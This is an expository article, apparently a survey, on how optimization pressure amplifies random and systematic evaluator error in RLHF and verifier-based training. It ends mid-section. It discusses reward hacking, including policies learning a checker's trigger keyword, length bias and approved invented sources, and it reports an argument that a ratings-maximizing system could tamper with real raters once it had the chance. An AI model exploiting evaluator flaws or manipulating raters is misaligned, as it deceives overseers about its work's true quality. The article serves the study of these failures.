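# How optimization pressure amplifies systematic and random evaluator error

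## Feedback training and the kinds of evaluator error

In AI training, an evaluator is whatever scores a model's outputs. It may be a person who compares two answers, a neural network that predicts such comparisons, a language model acting as a judge, or a program that runs tests. Developers use the scores to train the model to produce more outputs like those that scored well. All evaluators make mistakes. For example, a tired rater may pick the worse of two answers, or a test suite may pass a broken program. The training signal therefore reflects both the quality of an output and the evaluator's error in judging it.

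### From ratings to a trained model

A language model starts out as a network that predicts the next piece of text. Given a question, it may continue with more questions. The usual remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks into three steps. First, developers train the network on worked examples until it can follow instructions. Then they collect human preferences and use them to fit a reward model, a second network that predicts what raters would approve of. Finally, they adjust the language model so its outputs score higher on the reward model. Researchers call the model being adjusted the policy. For each prompt, the policy gives a probability distribution over possible outputs, and training moves probability from some outputs to others.

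The preferences mostly come from comparisons. A rater reads a prompt and two answers and marks which is better, often on a five- or eight-point scale that runs from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other. The eight-point scale has no midpoint, so it rules out ties. Before training, developers commonly reduce the mark to a single bit that records which answer won. Some instead ask for absolute marks from 1 to 5, or collect the thumbs up and thumbs down that users click in a chat product. As Lambert points out, the winning answer is only the better of the two shown, so both may be wrong.

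Such labels can come from AI feedback and automatic task verifiers as well as from people, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning. The book notes that the choice of source determines which distinctions the reward model can learn.

The standard way to fit a reward model to pairwise comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the gap between two answers' scores, r_A and r_B, into the probability that a rater prefers A to B:

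P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Fitting adjusts the network until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predictions, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

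The formula predicts that a rater will occasionally pick the weaker answer, but it has no separate term for a bias such as always picking the longer one. The fitted score represents whatever features of the answers drove the raters' choices, as *From Approximation to Emergence* explains, so if length drove them, it becomes part of the score.

Developers commonly use a reward model in one of two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs for a prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's parameters. Reinforcement learning does change them. The policy writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The cycle then repeats with outputs from the updated policy, and these may be quite different from anything the raters saw.

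Optimization pressure is the general name for how hard either method pushes towards high scores. One can measure it by the number of candidates n, by the number of training steps, or by how far the policy has moved. The usual measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the new policy π and the starting policy π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

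The sum runs over all outputs y. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence simplifies to log n − (n − 1)/n, the formula that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses throughout. Keeping the best of 1,000 outputs therefore gives a divergence of about 5.9 nats.

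In reinforcement learning, developers often penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point. They maximize the expected score minus β times the KL divergence between the new policy and the old one, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is large when the new policy puts a lot of probability on outputs that were very unlikely under the old one. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) explains the reasoning. The reward model's errors are presumably small within the range of outputs it learned from, and a policy that stays near its starting point also stays near that range. The penalty measures only distance from the old policy and contains no information about which outputs the reward model misjudges.

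### Checkers that pass or fail

For mathematics and programming, developers can often do without a reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares the final answer with an answer key, or runs the submitted code against a set of tests, and returns 1 or 0. In a widely used version, the policy writes several answers to the same problem, and the algorithm compares each answer's score with the group's average. If one answer in four passes, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the passing answer more probable and the other three less probable, whether or not the passing answer deserved to pass.

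A pass/fail checker can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a wrong output that passes, and a *false negative* is a correct output that fails. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of such errors, gives a simple example of a false negative, in which the answer key has "1/2", the policy writes "0.5", and a checker that compares the two strings character by character rejects the answer. For false positives, the survey cites an automated attack on a software repair benchmark. On 28.5% of the sampled tasks, the attack found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests.

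A checker's false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that pass, not the share of passed outputs that are wrong. If 90 of 100 answers are wrong, a checker with a 10% false positive rate and no false negatives passes nine wrong answers and all ten right ones, so nearly half of the answers it passes are wrong. When the policy rarely succeeds, a large share of rewards can go to wrong answers even if the checker's false positive rate is low.

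These terms also apply to human evaluators. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) defines a human false positive as a case where a rater judges a wrong output to be correct. The raters had three minutes to check an answer about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments), or ten minutes to check a program.

### Approval as true quality plus error

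It helps to put all these evaluators into one notation, which comes from Kwa and colleagues:

U = V + X

Let V be the true quality of an output, U its approval (the score the evaluator gives it), and X = U − V the evaluator's error. For a pass/fail checker, V and U are each 0 or 1, so X is +1 for a false positive, −1 for a false negative, and 0 for a correct verdict. For a reward model, X can be any number, once V and U are on a common scale.

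What counts as an error depends on how the task's designers define V. If only the final answer matters in a mathematics task, a correct answer that rests on faulty reasoning has V = 1. Gupta and Joshi observe that if the reasoning matters, the same output is wrong and a checker that passes it has produced a false positive. In practice, researchers use a more resource-intensive evaluator in place of V. Wen and colleagues, for example, counted a program as correct if it passed all of a problem's tests, which people had written without a time limit and which averaged about 34 per problem.

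An evaluator's error is *random* if, given true quality V, it is independent of the prompt and the output. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produce such errors on purpose in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by flipping a checker's verdict with a fixed probability, so that, say, 20% of wrong answers pass, no matter which wrong answers they are. The definition conditions on V because a checker that returns only 0 or 1 can err upwards only on wrong answers and downwards only on right ones, so its error always depends on V. Since a random error depends on nothing else, the policy's choice of words or format cannot change the rate at which wrong answers pass or right answers fail.

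A *systematic* error depends on some property of the prompt or the output. One of the altered checkers in Egashira and colleagues' experiments fails every correct answer that contains a certain piece of mathematical formatting. Human raters also make systematic errors. Lambert notes that they favor long answers and flattery, and tend to judge an answer by its opening words. The frequency of a systematic error therefore changes when the policy starts to produce more or less of the property that triggers it.

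An error is *difficulty-dependent* if it grows with how hard the output is to judge. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, one checker that works without an answer key rejected 49.0% of the correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. An average over all the problems would not show this difference.

When several evaluators judge the same output, *shared* error is the part of their error that they have in common. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading language models judging as a panel have about two effective votes between them, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

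Errors also differ in how large their extremes are. A *heavy-tailed* error is one whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential rate. In the formal definition that Kwa and colleagues use, an error X is heavy-tailed if e^(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every t > 0. If the chance of an error above x falls like e^(−x), it is about 1 in 22,000 at x = 10 and about 1 in 485 million at x = 20. If it falls like 1/x², it is 1 in 100 at x = 10 and still 1 in 400 at x = 20. A reward model with heavy-tailed error might be roughly right about ordinary text but give an enormous score to some odd string of rare words. A pass/fail checker cannot have a heavy-tailed error, because its error never exceeds 1. Strictly speaking, a model that accepts only inputs of limited length cannot have one either, because it has finitely many possible scores. Kwa and colleagues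 therefore treat an error as heavy-tailed in effect if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well.

The last kind is the *exploitable* error, a systematic false approval whose trigger the policy can produce often enough for training to reinforce it. Egashira and colleagues built a checker that passes any output containing a chosen keyword, such as "Certainly", whether or not the sum is right. Chat models often open with that word, so the policy is likely to produce it. If the keyword were a string that the policy practically never writes, the checker would be just as faulty, but the error would not be exploitable, because training can only reinforce what the policy at least sometimes does. Whether an error is exploitable therefore depends on the policy as well as the evaluator.

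These kinds of error overlap. For example, a preference for long answers is systematic, shared if most raters have it, and exploitable by nearly any policy because writing longer answers is easy.

### Two meanings of "unbiased noise"

Evaluator error is unbiased noise if it is zero on average, but the average can be over repeated ratings of one output or over many different outputs. This makes the common claim that unbiased noise is harmless ambiguous.

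*Fresh* error is drawn anew at every rating, as when a rater's attention lapses on Tuesday but not on Wednesday. Repeated ratings can average it out because it depends on the occasion rather than the output. If fresh errors on an output have mean zero, the mean of 100 independent ratings has a tenth of the spread of a single rating, and with enough ratings the score approaches true quality. The mean-zero condition doesn't fit pass/fail verdicts, because a flipped verdict on a wrong answer is always an error upwards. But if fresh error flips verdicts less than half the time in each direction, the majority of many independent verdicts will be right.

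*Fixed* error is the same every time an output is rated. For example, a trained reward model gives the same text the same score each time, so repeating the rating adds no information. Fixed errors may still average to zero across all outputs, with overscored answers balancing underscored ones.

That balance across all the outputs the policy could produce offers little protection once somebody starts to select, because selection favors overscored outputs. Suppose all the candidate answers to a prompt are equally good, and the evaluator scores half of them one point too high and half one point too low. The mean error is zero. If somebody draws two answers at random and keeps the one with the higher score, at least one of the pair is overscored three times in four. An overscored answer wins in those cases, so the winner's mean error is +0.5. With ten draws, an overscored answer wins 1,023 times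 in 1,024.

If each candidate is rated only once, random error can also determine which output wins best-of-n selection, because an output can win with a lucky score. That luck doesn't carry over if the winner is rated again, whereas systematic error recurs with each rating and so rewards the same output at every training step.

The word "independent" adds to the confusion, because an evaluator's errors can be independent of the output's true quality or of the output itself. Fixed error depends on which output the evaluator is scoring, so it is not strictly random by the definition given earlier. It can still look random, since it may be statistically independent of true quality and may not be predictable from length, format or subject. Gao and colleagues describe this situation in a toy example in which the score equals true quality plus independent noise, and some of the optimization pressure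 goes into selecting for the noise. The distinction matters in a current dispute over whether the tolerance of neural networks for random label noise answers the worry about human bias.

The danger is usually called Goodhart's law, which Kwa and colleagues quote in Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Taken literally, the law is too sweeping for evaluators, because feedback training produces useful models even though every evaluator makes some errors. But researchers have also documented over-optimization, in which further optimization raises approval while true quality falls. The more specific question is which errors optimization averages away and which it amplifies.

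## Random and structured label noise in deep networks

The best-known evidence that training averages out errors comes from image classification, in which a network learns from labelled examples to sort pictures into classes. Researchers can corrupt the labels to any degree, train a network on them and then test it on correct ones. These experiments don't select outputs for approval, so they show only what a network learns from faulty labels. They matter here because they can seem to imply that biased human ratings will do only limited damage.

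### Diluting clean labels with random ones

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added α randomly labelled examples for each one. Earlier researchers had replaced correct labels with wrong ones, so more noise also meant fewer correct examples. Adding noisy examples without removing correct ones separates the effect of noise from the effect of having fewer correct examples.

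A small convolutional network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, still classified 91% of test images correctly when there were 100 random labels for every clean one. About one random label in ten is correct by chance, so about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, compared with 10.1 if all of them had been random. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs in ten classes, a much deeper network reached 85% with 10 random labels per clean one. On ImageNet, a larger and harder collection of photographs, accuracy was 70% with 5 random labels per clean one, counting an answer as correct if the true class was among the network's top five guesses. Larger networks generally tolerated more noise. A perceptron, the simplest network tested, reached only 40% on MNIST with 100 random labels per clean one.

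Networks need more training data to tolerate this noise. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were 10 random labels for each, and about 10,000 when there were 50. The training set grew from 22,000 examples to 510,000. Rolnick and colleagues found that the number of clean labels needed rises slightly faster than the ratio of noisy to clean ones. They also note that clean labels are always more useful than the same number of noisy ones.

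In most of these runs, the same image appeared many times, once with its correct label and otherwise with a newly drawn random one. That resembles error that is redrawn each time an image is labeled, which a network could cope with by averaging each image's labels. But Rolnick and colleagues also ran a version in which every noisy label belonged to a different image, and the results were essentially identical. Label errors that are fixed for each image can therefore still average out, provided that the errors on similar images differ, because the network averages over similar images as well as repeated ones.

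Real labellers make some mistakes more often than others. For example, they are more likely to take a 4 for a 9 than for a 0. In a second MNIST experiment, Rolnick and colleagues therefore used 20 noisy labels per clean one and gradually concentrated them on particular wrong classes. A parameter δ sets how uneven the noise is. At δ = 0 all the wrong labels are equally common, and at δ = 1 the most common wrong label is as common as the right one. The researchers tried concentrating the noise on the classes that a network most easily confuses with the right one, on those it least easily confuses, and on classes in random order. In all three cases accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until δ was nearly 1. A drop is expected at that point, because a network that picks the most common label then has two labels that are about equally common.

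Mislabelled images did less harm when they came from outside the task. Rolnick and colleagues added photographs from a related dataset, CIFAR-100, to CIFAR-10 and gave them random CIFAR-10 labels. Accuracy fell about half as much as it did with mislabelled CIFAR-10 images. Images of pure static did no measurable harm.

### Why the noise cancels

At each training step, the algorithm takes a batch of examples, computes the change to the network's parameters that would make each example's label more probable, and applies the average change. Rolnick and colleagues suggest that the changes from random labels roughly cancel within a batch, while those from correct labels add up. If so, training with larger batches should tolerate more noise, and it did when the batch size rose from 32 to 256. A similar cancellation occurs when a policy learns from noisy rewards.

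The limiting case makes the argument exact. With m classes and an infinitely large batch, the average loss on an image is proportional to

−log ŷ_true − (α/m) Σ log ŷ_k

where ŷ_k is the probability that the network gives to class k and the sum runs over all m classes. The first part is the ordinary loss with correct labels. The second part comes from the noise, and it is smallest when all the classes have equal probability. Uniform noise therefore pulls the network towards indecision without pulling it towards any particular wrong answer. With ten classes and α = 20, the best attainable output gives the true class 14.3% and every other class 9.5%. The network is very unsure, but its first choice is right. When Rolnick and colleagues trained a network directly on this loss, its accuracy did not fall as α increased.

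Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, turn this observation into a theorem. Symmetric noise replaces each correct label, with probability α, by a wrong one chosen evenly from the other K − 1 classes (their α is a flip rate, unlike the dilution ratio above). If p_k is the true probability that an image belongs to class k, the probability that its noisy label is k is

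q_k = (1 − α − α/(K − 1)) p_k + α/(K − 1)

As long as α is below (K − 1)/K, the factor in front of p_k is positive, so the class with the highest p_k also has the highest q_k. Given the exact noisy probabilities, a classifier can therefore do as well as the best possible one by picking the most probable label, even without the noise rate. For ten classes the limit is 90%. In the most extreme MNIST experiment, with 100 random labels per clean one, 89.1% of the labels were wrong, just below this limit.

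The theorem requires that the amount of data grow indefinitely and that the network be *L₁-consistent*, meaning that the average absolute gap between its estimates and the actual noisy probabilities shrinks to zero as the data grow. Deep networks do not have this property in general, but mathematicians have proved it for certain networks with fewer parameters than training examples and for some larger ones under particular training procedures. Priebe and colleagues did not enforce L₁-consistency in their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, yet accuracy still declined very slowly until the noise neared the limit, which suggests that the condition is stricter than necessary.

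The result also needs the noise to be symmetric. Suppose there are two classes, and labellers get one wrong at a rate α and the other at a rate β, both below one half. Priebe and colleagues quote an older bound by which the final error rate can exceed the best possible one by a factor of

1 + 2|α − β| / (1 − 2 max(α, β))

With noise rates of 10% and 30%, the factor is 2, but it multiplies the error of the best possible classifier, which is zero if no image is ambiguous. So unequal noise rates below one half matter only for images that could reasonably belong to either class.

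The same reasoning explains why networks tolerate less label noise when the errors are lopsided. In *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) consider noise that depends on the true class, where a fraction ε of a class's labels go to s wrong classes. If the errors are spread evenly, the right label keeps a share of 1 − ε and each wrong label gets ε/s. These shares are equal at ε = s/(s + 1), which they call the tipping point. If the errors are spread over 999 other classes, the right label remains the most common until 99.9% of labels are wrong. If they all go to a single other class, the right label stops being the most common at 50%, regardless of the number of classes.

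### Noise that depends on the image

Rolnick and colleagues state that even in their structured noise, the wrong label can depend on the correct class but not on the image. A neat 4 is as likely to be mislabeled as a 9 as a badly drawn one. In the terms used earlier, this noise is still random. They also assume that no adversary chose the errors, and their experiments include no error like a rater's preference for long answers.

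Suppose a network learns to predict raters' marks of good or bad, and the raters carelessly flip 40% of their marks at random. Among 100 similar answers, about 60 will have the right mark. More data removes the problem, because the chance that the majority of marks is wrong falls from about 2% with 100 similar answers to less than one in a billion with 1,000.

In the second case, the raters are careful and get only 10% of their marks wrong, a quarter of the rate in the first case, but all their mistakes are on one type of answer. One answer in eight cites a source that doesn't exist. All such answers are bad, but the raters approve 80% of them, or 10% of all answers. Because the most common mark for these answers is wrong, a network that predicts marks well will learn that invented sources earn approval. More data reinforces this error. The network's accuracy levels off at 87.5% because it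 misjudges every answer with an invented source, whereas the network trained on the first case's marks can approach 100%.

Oyen and colleagues tested this kind of noise, which they call feature-dependent. Most of the experiments used artificial data, points on a plane in up to ten overlapping clusters, because the true probability of each class is then known at every point. They trained a small network on 100 points per class and compared several rules for choosing which labels to flip. One rule mostly flipped points near the boundary between two classes. Another, called GapMax, mostly flipped points far from any boundary and gave each one the wrong label that was most probable there. GapMax did the most damage, lowering accuracy significantly even when only 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong. As in the example of the invented sources, this is because enough flips deep inside a class create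 a patch where the wrong label is in the majority, with a new boundary around it, while flips near an existing boundary only blur a line that was already uncertain.

They also tried flipping every point's label with the same probability, so that only the choice of wrong label depended on the point's position. The results were statistically indistinguishable from those for class-dependent noise, so the effect of label noise depends mainly on where the errors fall.

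A weakness of this evidence is that its worst case has labellers failing on the clearest examples, whereas Oyen and colleagues expect real labelling errors to occur mostly on ambiguous ones, such as a blurred photograph or a patient with contradictory test results. Ambiguous cases lie near the class boundaries, where flipped labels do less harm. It would be odd for a labeller to get a clear photograph of a cat wrong, but it is less odd for a rater to approve an answer with an invented source. An expert with plenty of time may see that the answer is bad, while a rater who doesn't check the source may think it is clearly good.

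The results on photographs are also milder. Oyen and colleagues corrupted CIFAR-10 by choosing which labels to flip, and what to change them to, with an image hash, a short code that is similar for pictures that look alike. They compared class-dependent with feature-dependent noise for several training methods designed to cope with bad labels. The table shows two of these methods when the wrong labels come from the two nearest classes. CleanLab removes examples it identifies as mislabelled, and MixUp trains on blends of pairs of images and their labels.

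| Wrong labels | CleanLab, class-dependent | CleanLab, feature-dependent | MixUp, class-dependent | MixUp, feature-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 88.9% | 88.5% | 90.5% | 89.9% |
| 40% | 86.3% | 84.3% | 86.3% | 78.3% |
| 60% | 73.1% | 56.9% | 64.3% | 53.6% |

At 20% noise, the type of noise hardly matters. At 40%, it makes a difference of 2 points for CleanLab and 8 for MixUp. Feature-dependent noise can even be less harmful than class-dependent noise when all the wrong labels go to a single nearest class. With 60% of labels wrong in this way, MixUp scored 12% under class-dependent noise and 42% under feature-dependent noise. At that rate, class-dependent noise made wrong labels the majority for every image in a class, whereas feature-dependent noise presumably left some images with mostly correct labels. Dependence on the image is therefore harmful only when it makes wrong labels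 the majority for some images, which can happen at a low overall error rate but doesn't have to.

Researchers designed the label errors in both the artificial points and the photographs. Data with real errors are harder to interpret. Oyen and colleagues mention two earlier studies that used labels collected from the web, but these studies also changed the mix of images between training and testing, so their results don't isolate the effect of the labels. Rolnick and colleagues suspect that naturally noisy datasets work well because their errors mostly fall on related classes. Such errors did slightly less harm in the structured experiment than errors on random classes. Their explanation is plausible for photographs but less reassuring for human ratings of text, since preferring a long or flattering answer isn't a confusion between neighboring classes.

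### Does label-noise robustness answer the worry about biased raters?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a well-known statement of that worry in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will kill everyone. Item 20 starts from the premise that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best prediction of their ratings must therefore predict the errors too, so a network that learns the ratings faithfully learns an inaccurate description of what people want. Yudkowsky then claims that a system that perfectly learns and perfectly maximizes the rewards people assign will kill them.

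In Zack Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), the optimist, Simplicia, raises an empirical objection to the argument about rater error, which she grants sounds plausible as philosophy. A network can learn MNIST from twenty noisy labels for every correct one, provided that the correct label stays slightly more common than the most common wrong one. She asks why this doesn't predict that biased ratings will cause a small loss of performance rather than death. She isn't sure how far to trust the extrapolation, and allows that both outcomes may be possible for different kinds of system. The dialogue ends before the pessimist, Doomimir, can offer evidence for his side.

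The researchers chose the errors in the label-noise experiments, so we need studies of human raters to learn whether raters' errors are in fact systematic.

These results do bear on the premise that a network will learn whatever systematic errors there are, and Simplicia has a point. "This digit often has the label 7" is a regular error that can be described briefly, yet in the structured experiment it barely affected the network's top prediction. So a pattern in the errors isn't enough to make a network's answers wrong.

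However, with her proviso she concedes much of what Yudkowsky's argument needs. Rolnick and colleagues designed the noise so that the correct label was never less common than any other. Yudkowsky's claim concerns cases where raters predictably prefer the wrong answer, so the correct label isn't the most common one. In both the theory and the experiments, the network follows the majority. The label-noise results therefore support Yudkowsky where most ratings of some type of output are wrong, and Davis's optimist where errors are a minority for every type of output.

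Errors in a minority of labels can still matter when training a reward model. MNIST accuracy depends only on which class the network ranks first, so it doesn't reveal a bias too weak to change that class. The Bradley–Terry model, however, converts the full preference probability into a difference in scores. Suppose raters pick the better of two equally long answers 90% of the time, but only 70% of the time when the worse answer is 100 words longer. The majority is right in both cases, so a classifier that picked the likelier winner would make no mistakes. But the fitted score gap is 2.20 in the first case and 0.85 in the second, so the extra 100 words add 1.35 points. If this bonus grows in proportion to length, a worse answer that is 200 words longer gains 2.70 points and scores higher than the better answer, even if raters never compared two answers that differed so much in length.

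Label-noise experiments don't test Yudkowsky's claim about maximizing the ratings, because a classifier doesn't search for inputs that it will misjudge. Eli Tyre questions this claim in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue with a defender of item 20. He asks why we wouldn't just lose some value in the places where a reward model is wrong, if it is only a little off in a predictable direction. The defender replies that "a little off" would be fine if it held everywhere, but that human ratings are "predictably spectacularly far off" in many situations, and strong optimization finds those situations. He adds that item 20 alone doesn't rule out that an AI trained on examples of happy and unhappy people would produce more happy people on request. The item is about what happens if a system optimizes hard for ratings, not whether training produces such a system.

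Tyre doubts that the damage comes only from regions where the ratings are wildly wrong. At 20 he set himself the goal of reading more pages per day and drifted towards lighter books. Page count was only mildly imperfect throughout as a measure, but by pursuing it he still missed much of what he wanted from reading. If he is right, a modest bias is enough to cause some harm, though the harm in his example is far less severe than extinction.

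He also gives reasons to expect that training won't produce a pure maximizer of ratings. Feedback rewards both being good and looking good, so the system should come to be motivated partly by being good. With enough varied examples, the ratings might capture every feature of an outcome that people care about. The system may also adopt a simple rule, such as not hurting people, early in training, before it has a detailed model of how raters work. The defender answers that whenever the best outcome in training isn't the one rated highest, a system that pursues ratings gets more reward. A system that understands its training could avoid tampering with simulated raters because the real ones would mark it down, and then tamper with the real ones once it had the chance. The MNIST results don't help to decide between these accounts, which concern the motives a capable system would develop.

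Davis's dialogue raises the more practical question of whether developers can correct such errors as they find them. Simplicia cites a video-game agent that learned to run to the right-hand edge of a level instead of collecting the coin that was usually there. Placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed this. Doomimir asks whether anyone could have predicted that particular failure. Label noise is equally easy to fix once someone knows where the wrong labels are, because a modest number of correct labels can restore a correct majority there. It's much harder to fix if the people supplying the corrections share the raters' blind spot.

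The experiments also leave out changes in the outputs being judged. A classifier that misjudges one type of image loses accuracy in proportion to that type's fixed share of the test set. In the example of the invented sources, the raters' blind spot covered one answer in eight, but a policy can change that proportion. On a question the policy can't answer correctly, a bad answer with an invented source is approved 80% of the time, and a bad answer without one is never approved. Training will therefore make invented sources more common on those questions.

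## Independent and coherent errors in policy training

Independent errors mostly don't affect policy training much more than they affect image classification, even though a policy can change the outputs being judged. A few lines of algebra explain why. Errors that push the policy the same way on many prompts can affect training much more.

### How random flips shrink the learning signal

Suppose a checker should return r, which is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, but each verdict flips with probability e, whatever the prompt or output. The average verdict on an output is then

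(1 − e) r + e (1 − r) = e + (1 − 2e) r

The first term, e, is the same for right and wrong outputs. It cancels in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the group-comparison algorithm described earlier, because GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score. The result is the output's advantage, which on average is 1 − 2e times what a perfect checker would give. The update to the policy's parameters is a sum of terms proportional to the advantages, so on average it shrinks by the same factor. Wilson, Huang and Huang prove this for any e below one half in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026). The label-noise theorem for image classifiers has the same factor when there are two classes.

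In a group of four answers with one correct, a perfect checker gives the correct answer an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If the checker instead flips each verdict independently with probability e = 0.3, the correct answer passes 70% of the time and each wrong one 30% of the time, so the group's average score is 0.4 and the advantages average 0.3 and −0.1. On average, the training signal keeps its direction but shrinks to 40% of its original size. In about one group in five, however, the correct answer fails while at least one wrong answer passes, so training on that prompt reinforces a wrong answer and discourages the correct one.

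Real checkers rarely make both kinds of error equally often. If wrong outputs pass at one rate and correct outputs fail at another, the same algebra gives a shrinkage factor of

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

This quantity, called Youden's index, is also the pass rate of correct outputs minus the pass rate of wrong ones. A perfect checker has J = 1, and a checker that passes everything has J = 0 because both rates are 100%. If 50% of correct outputs pass and 60% of wrong ones do, J is −0.1.

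GRPO usually also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati et al., 2025) shows that this changes the shrinkage factor to J·σ/σ̃, where σ is the standard deviation of the true scores and σ̃ that of the noisy ones. For e = 0.3, the factor is still 0.40 on a prompt that the policy gets right half the time, but only about 0.09 on one that it gets right 1% of the time. With a perfect checker, dividing by the small standard deviation would magnify the rare success, but random passes keep the standard deviation large. Random errors therefore weaken learning most on prompts that the policy almost always gets wrong or almost always gets right.

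### Learning, drift and collapse

The shrinkage factor describes a single update. To follow a whole training run, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, treat each prompt as a choice between good and bad answers and let p be the probability of a bad one. With many samples and small steps, GRPO changes p at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ̃) p² (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is positive, bad answers die out. If J is negative, they take over, and if J is zero, the policy has no tendency to move either way. The equation also assumes that the policy sometimes gets the prompt right.

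Rad and colleagues summarize this as "rate, not fate". As long as J is positive, noise determines how fast the policy improves but not where it ends up. They estimate that training takes roughly twice as many steps at J = 0.5 as with a perfect checker.

That estimate is too optimistic late in training, as their own equation shows. If the policy initially gets a prompt wrong half the time, random flips with e = 0.3 make it take about 2.6 times as long to reduce the share of wrong answers to 25%, and more than 6 times as long to reduce it to 1%. When nearly all answers are correct, a perfect checker's scores hardly vary, so dividing by their standard deviation magnifies the effect of the few remaining failures. False negatives keep the scores varied, which prevents this magnification. In a run of fixed length, the delay will look like lower final accuracy.

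Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open language model, to write Python programs while they corrupted the verdicts at different rates. As predicted, accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But accuracy did not depend on J alone. Gupta and Joshi report that at J = 0.3, the model reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% without noise.

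The equation may explain this difference. Suppose the policy gets a problem right 15% of the time. With 60% false positives and 10% false negatives, the noisy scores have a standard deviation of 0.48. With the two rates swapped, J is the same but the standard deviation is 0.35, so learning is about 36% faster. On problems the policy usually gets wrong, false positives add more noise than false negatives because there are more wrong answers for them to affect.

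This assumes that the error rates are the same for all wrong outputs. A real test suite may let through one bug much more often than others. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes training on weak but real test suites, which accept too many programs but still have a clearly positive J. Wrong programs that passed became less common in one of the three model families, as the theory predicts. In the other two, their share stayed flat, even when the run was twice as long. Close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, which were concentrated on tasks that could be identified in advance from the code. So a positive average J was enough to prevent amplification here, although it hid large differences between tasks.

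### Why large batches cancel some errors

The 1 − 2e result is about averages, but each step of policy training uses a limited sample of verdicts. Whether a step goes in the right direction depends on how the errors in that sample combine. Wilson and colleagues analyze this using gradients. A prompt's gradient is the parameter change computed from its scored answers. Training sums these gradients over a batch and applies the sum to parameters that all the prompts share.

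In batches of 64 to 128 prompts, a prompt's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that prompt, and the rest came from the other prompts in the batch. A wrong score therefore has little effect on its own prompt, and any harm it does comes from combining with other wrong scores.

How gradients combine depends on how closely they align. For B vectors of typical length s, with an average alignment ρ between pairs, the length of the sum satisfies

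‖sum‖² = B s² (1 + (B − 1) ρ)

If the vectors have no common direction, ρ is zero and the sum grows as the square root of B, as in a random walk. If they have even a weak common direction, the second term starts to dominate at around B = 1/ρ, and the sum then grows in proportion to B. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the correct gradients had an average alignment of about 0.02. Any two of them were nearly at right angles, but beyond about 50 prompts their common direction dominated the sum.

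The effects of scoring errors are also summed over the batch. Wilson and colleagues split their effect into a part along the correct update, which only changes the length of the step, and a part at right angles to it, which they call misdirection. If the errors have no common direction, misdirection grows as the square root of the batch size while the correct signal grows in proportion to the batch size, so the ratio of misdirection to signal falls towards zero. If the errors do have a common direction, misdirection also grows in proportion to the batch size, and the ratio levels off.

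The next table applies their formula to an invented case. One prompt in five has wrong scores, the errors are as large as the correct gradients, and the correct gradients have an alignment of 0.02. Each entry is the misdirection as a fraction of the correct update.

| Prompts in the batch | Errors with no common direction | Errors with an alignment of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
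| 5,000 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.28 |

With small batches, independent and coherent errors look much the same. Only independent error improves substantially with more data, and coherent error never falls below 0.28.

Wilson and colleagues developed this account to explain why a model can learn from its own majority vote. In that method, the policy writes 16 answers to a problem, and training treats the most common final answer as correct, though it is often wrong. In one batch, 76 prompts had a wrong majority answer. On 82% of them, the combined update still made the correct answer more likely, because the other prompts outweighed the mistake. The errors from wrong majorities were no more aligned with one another than those from a purely random reward.

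### Random flips and a length rule at the same error rate

Wilson and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that the structure of errors matters, comparing random and systematic errors at a fixed error rate. They took one set of answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base to 636 mathematics problems and corrupted the correct verdicts in two ways. In one version they flipped verdicts at random. In the other they flipped about the same share by applying one rule to every prompt, failing the longest correct answers and passing the shortest wrong ones.

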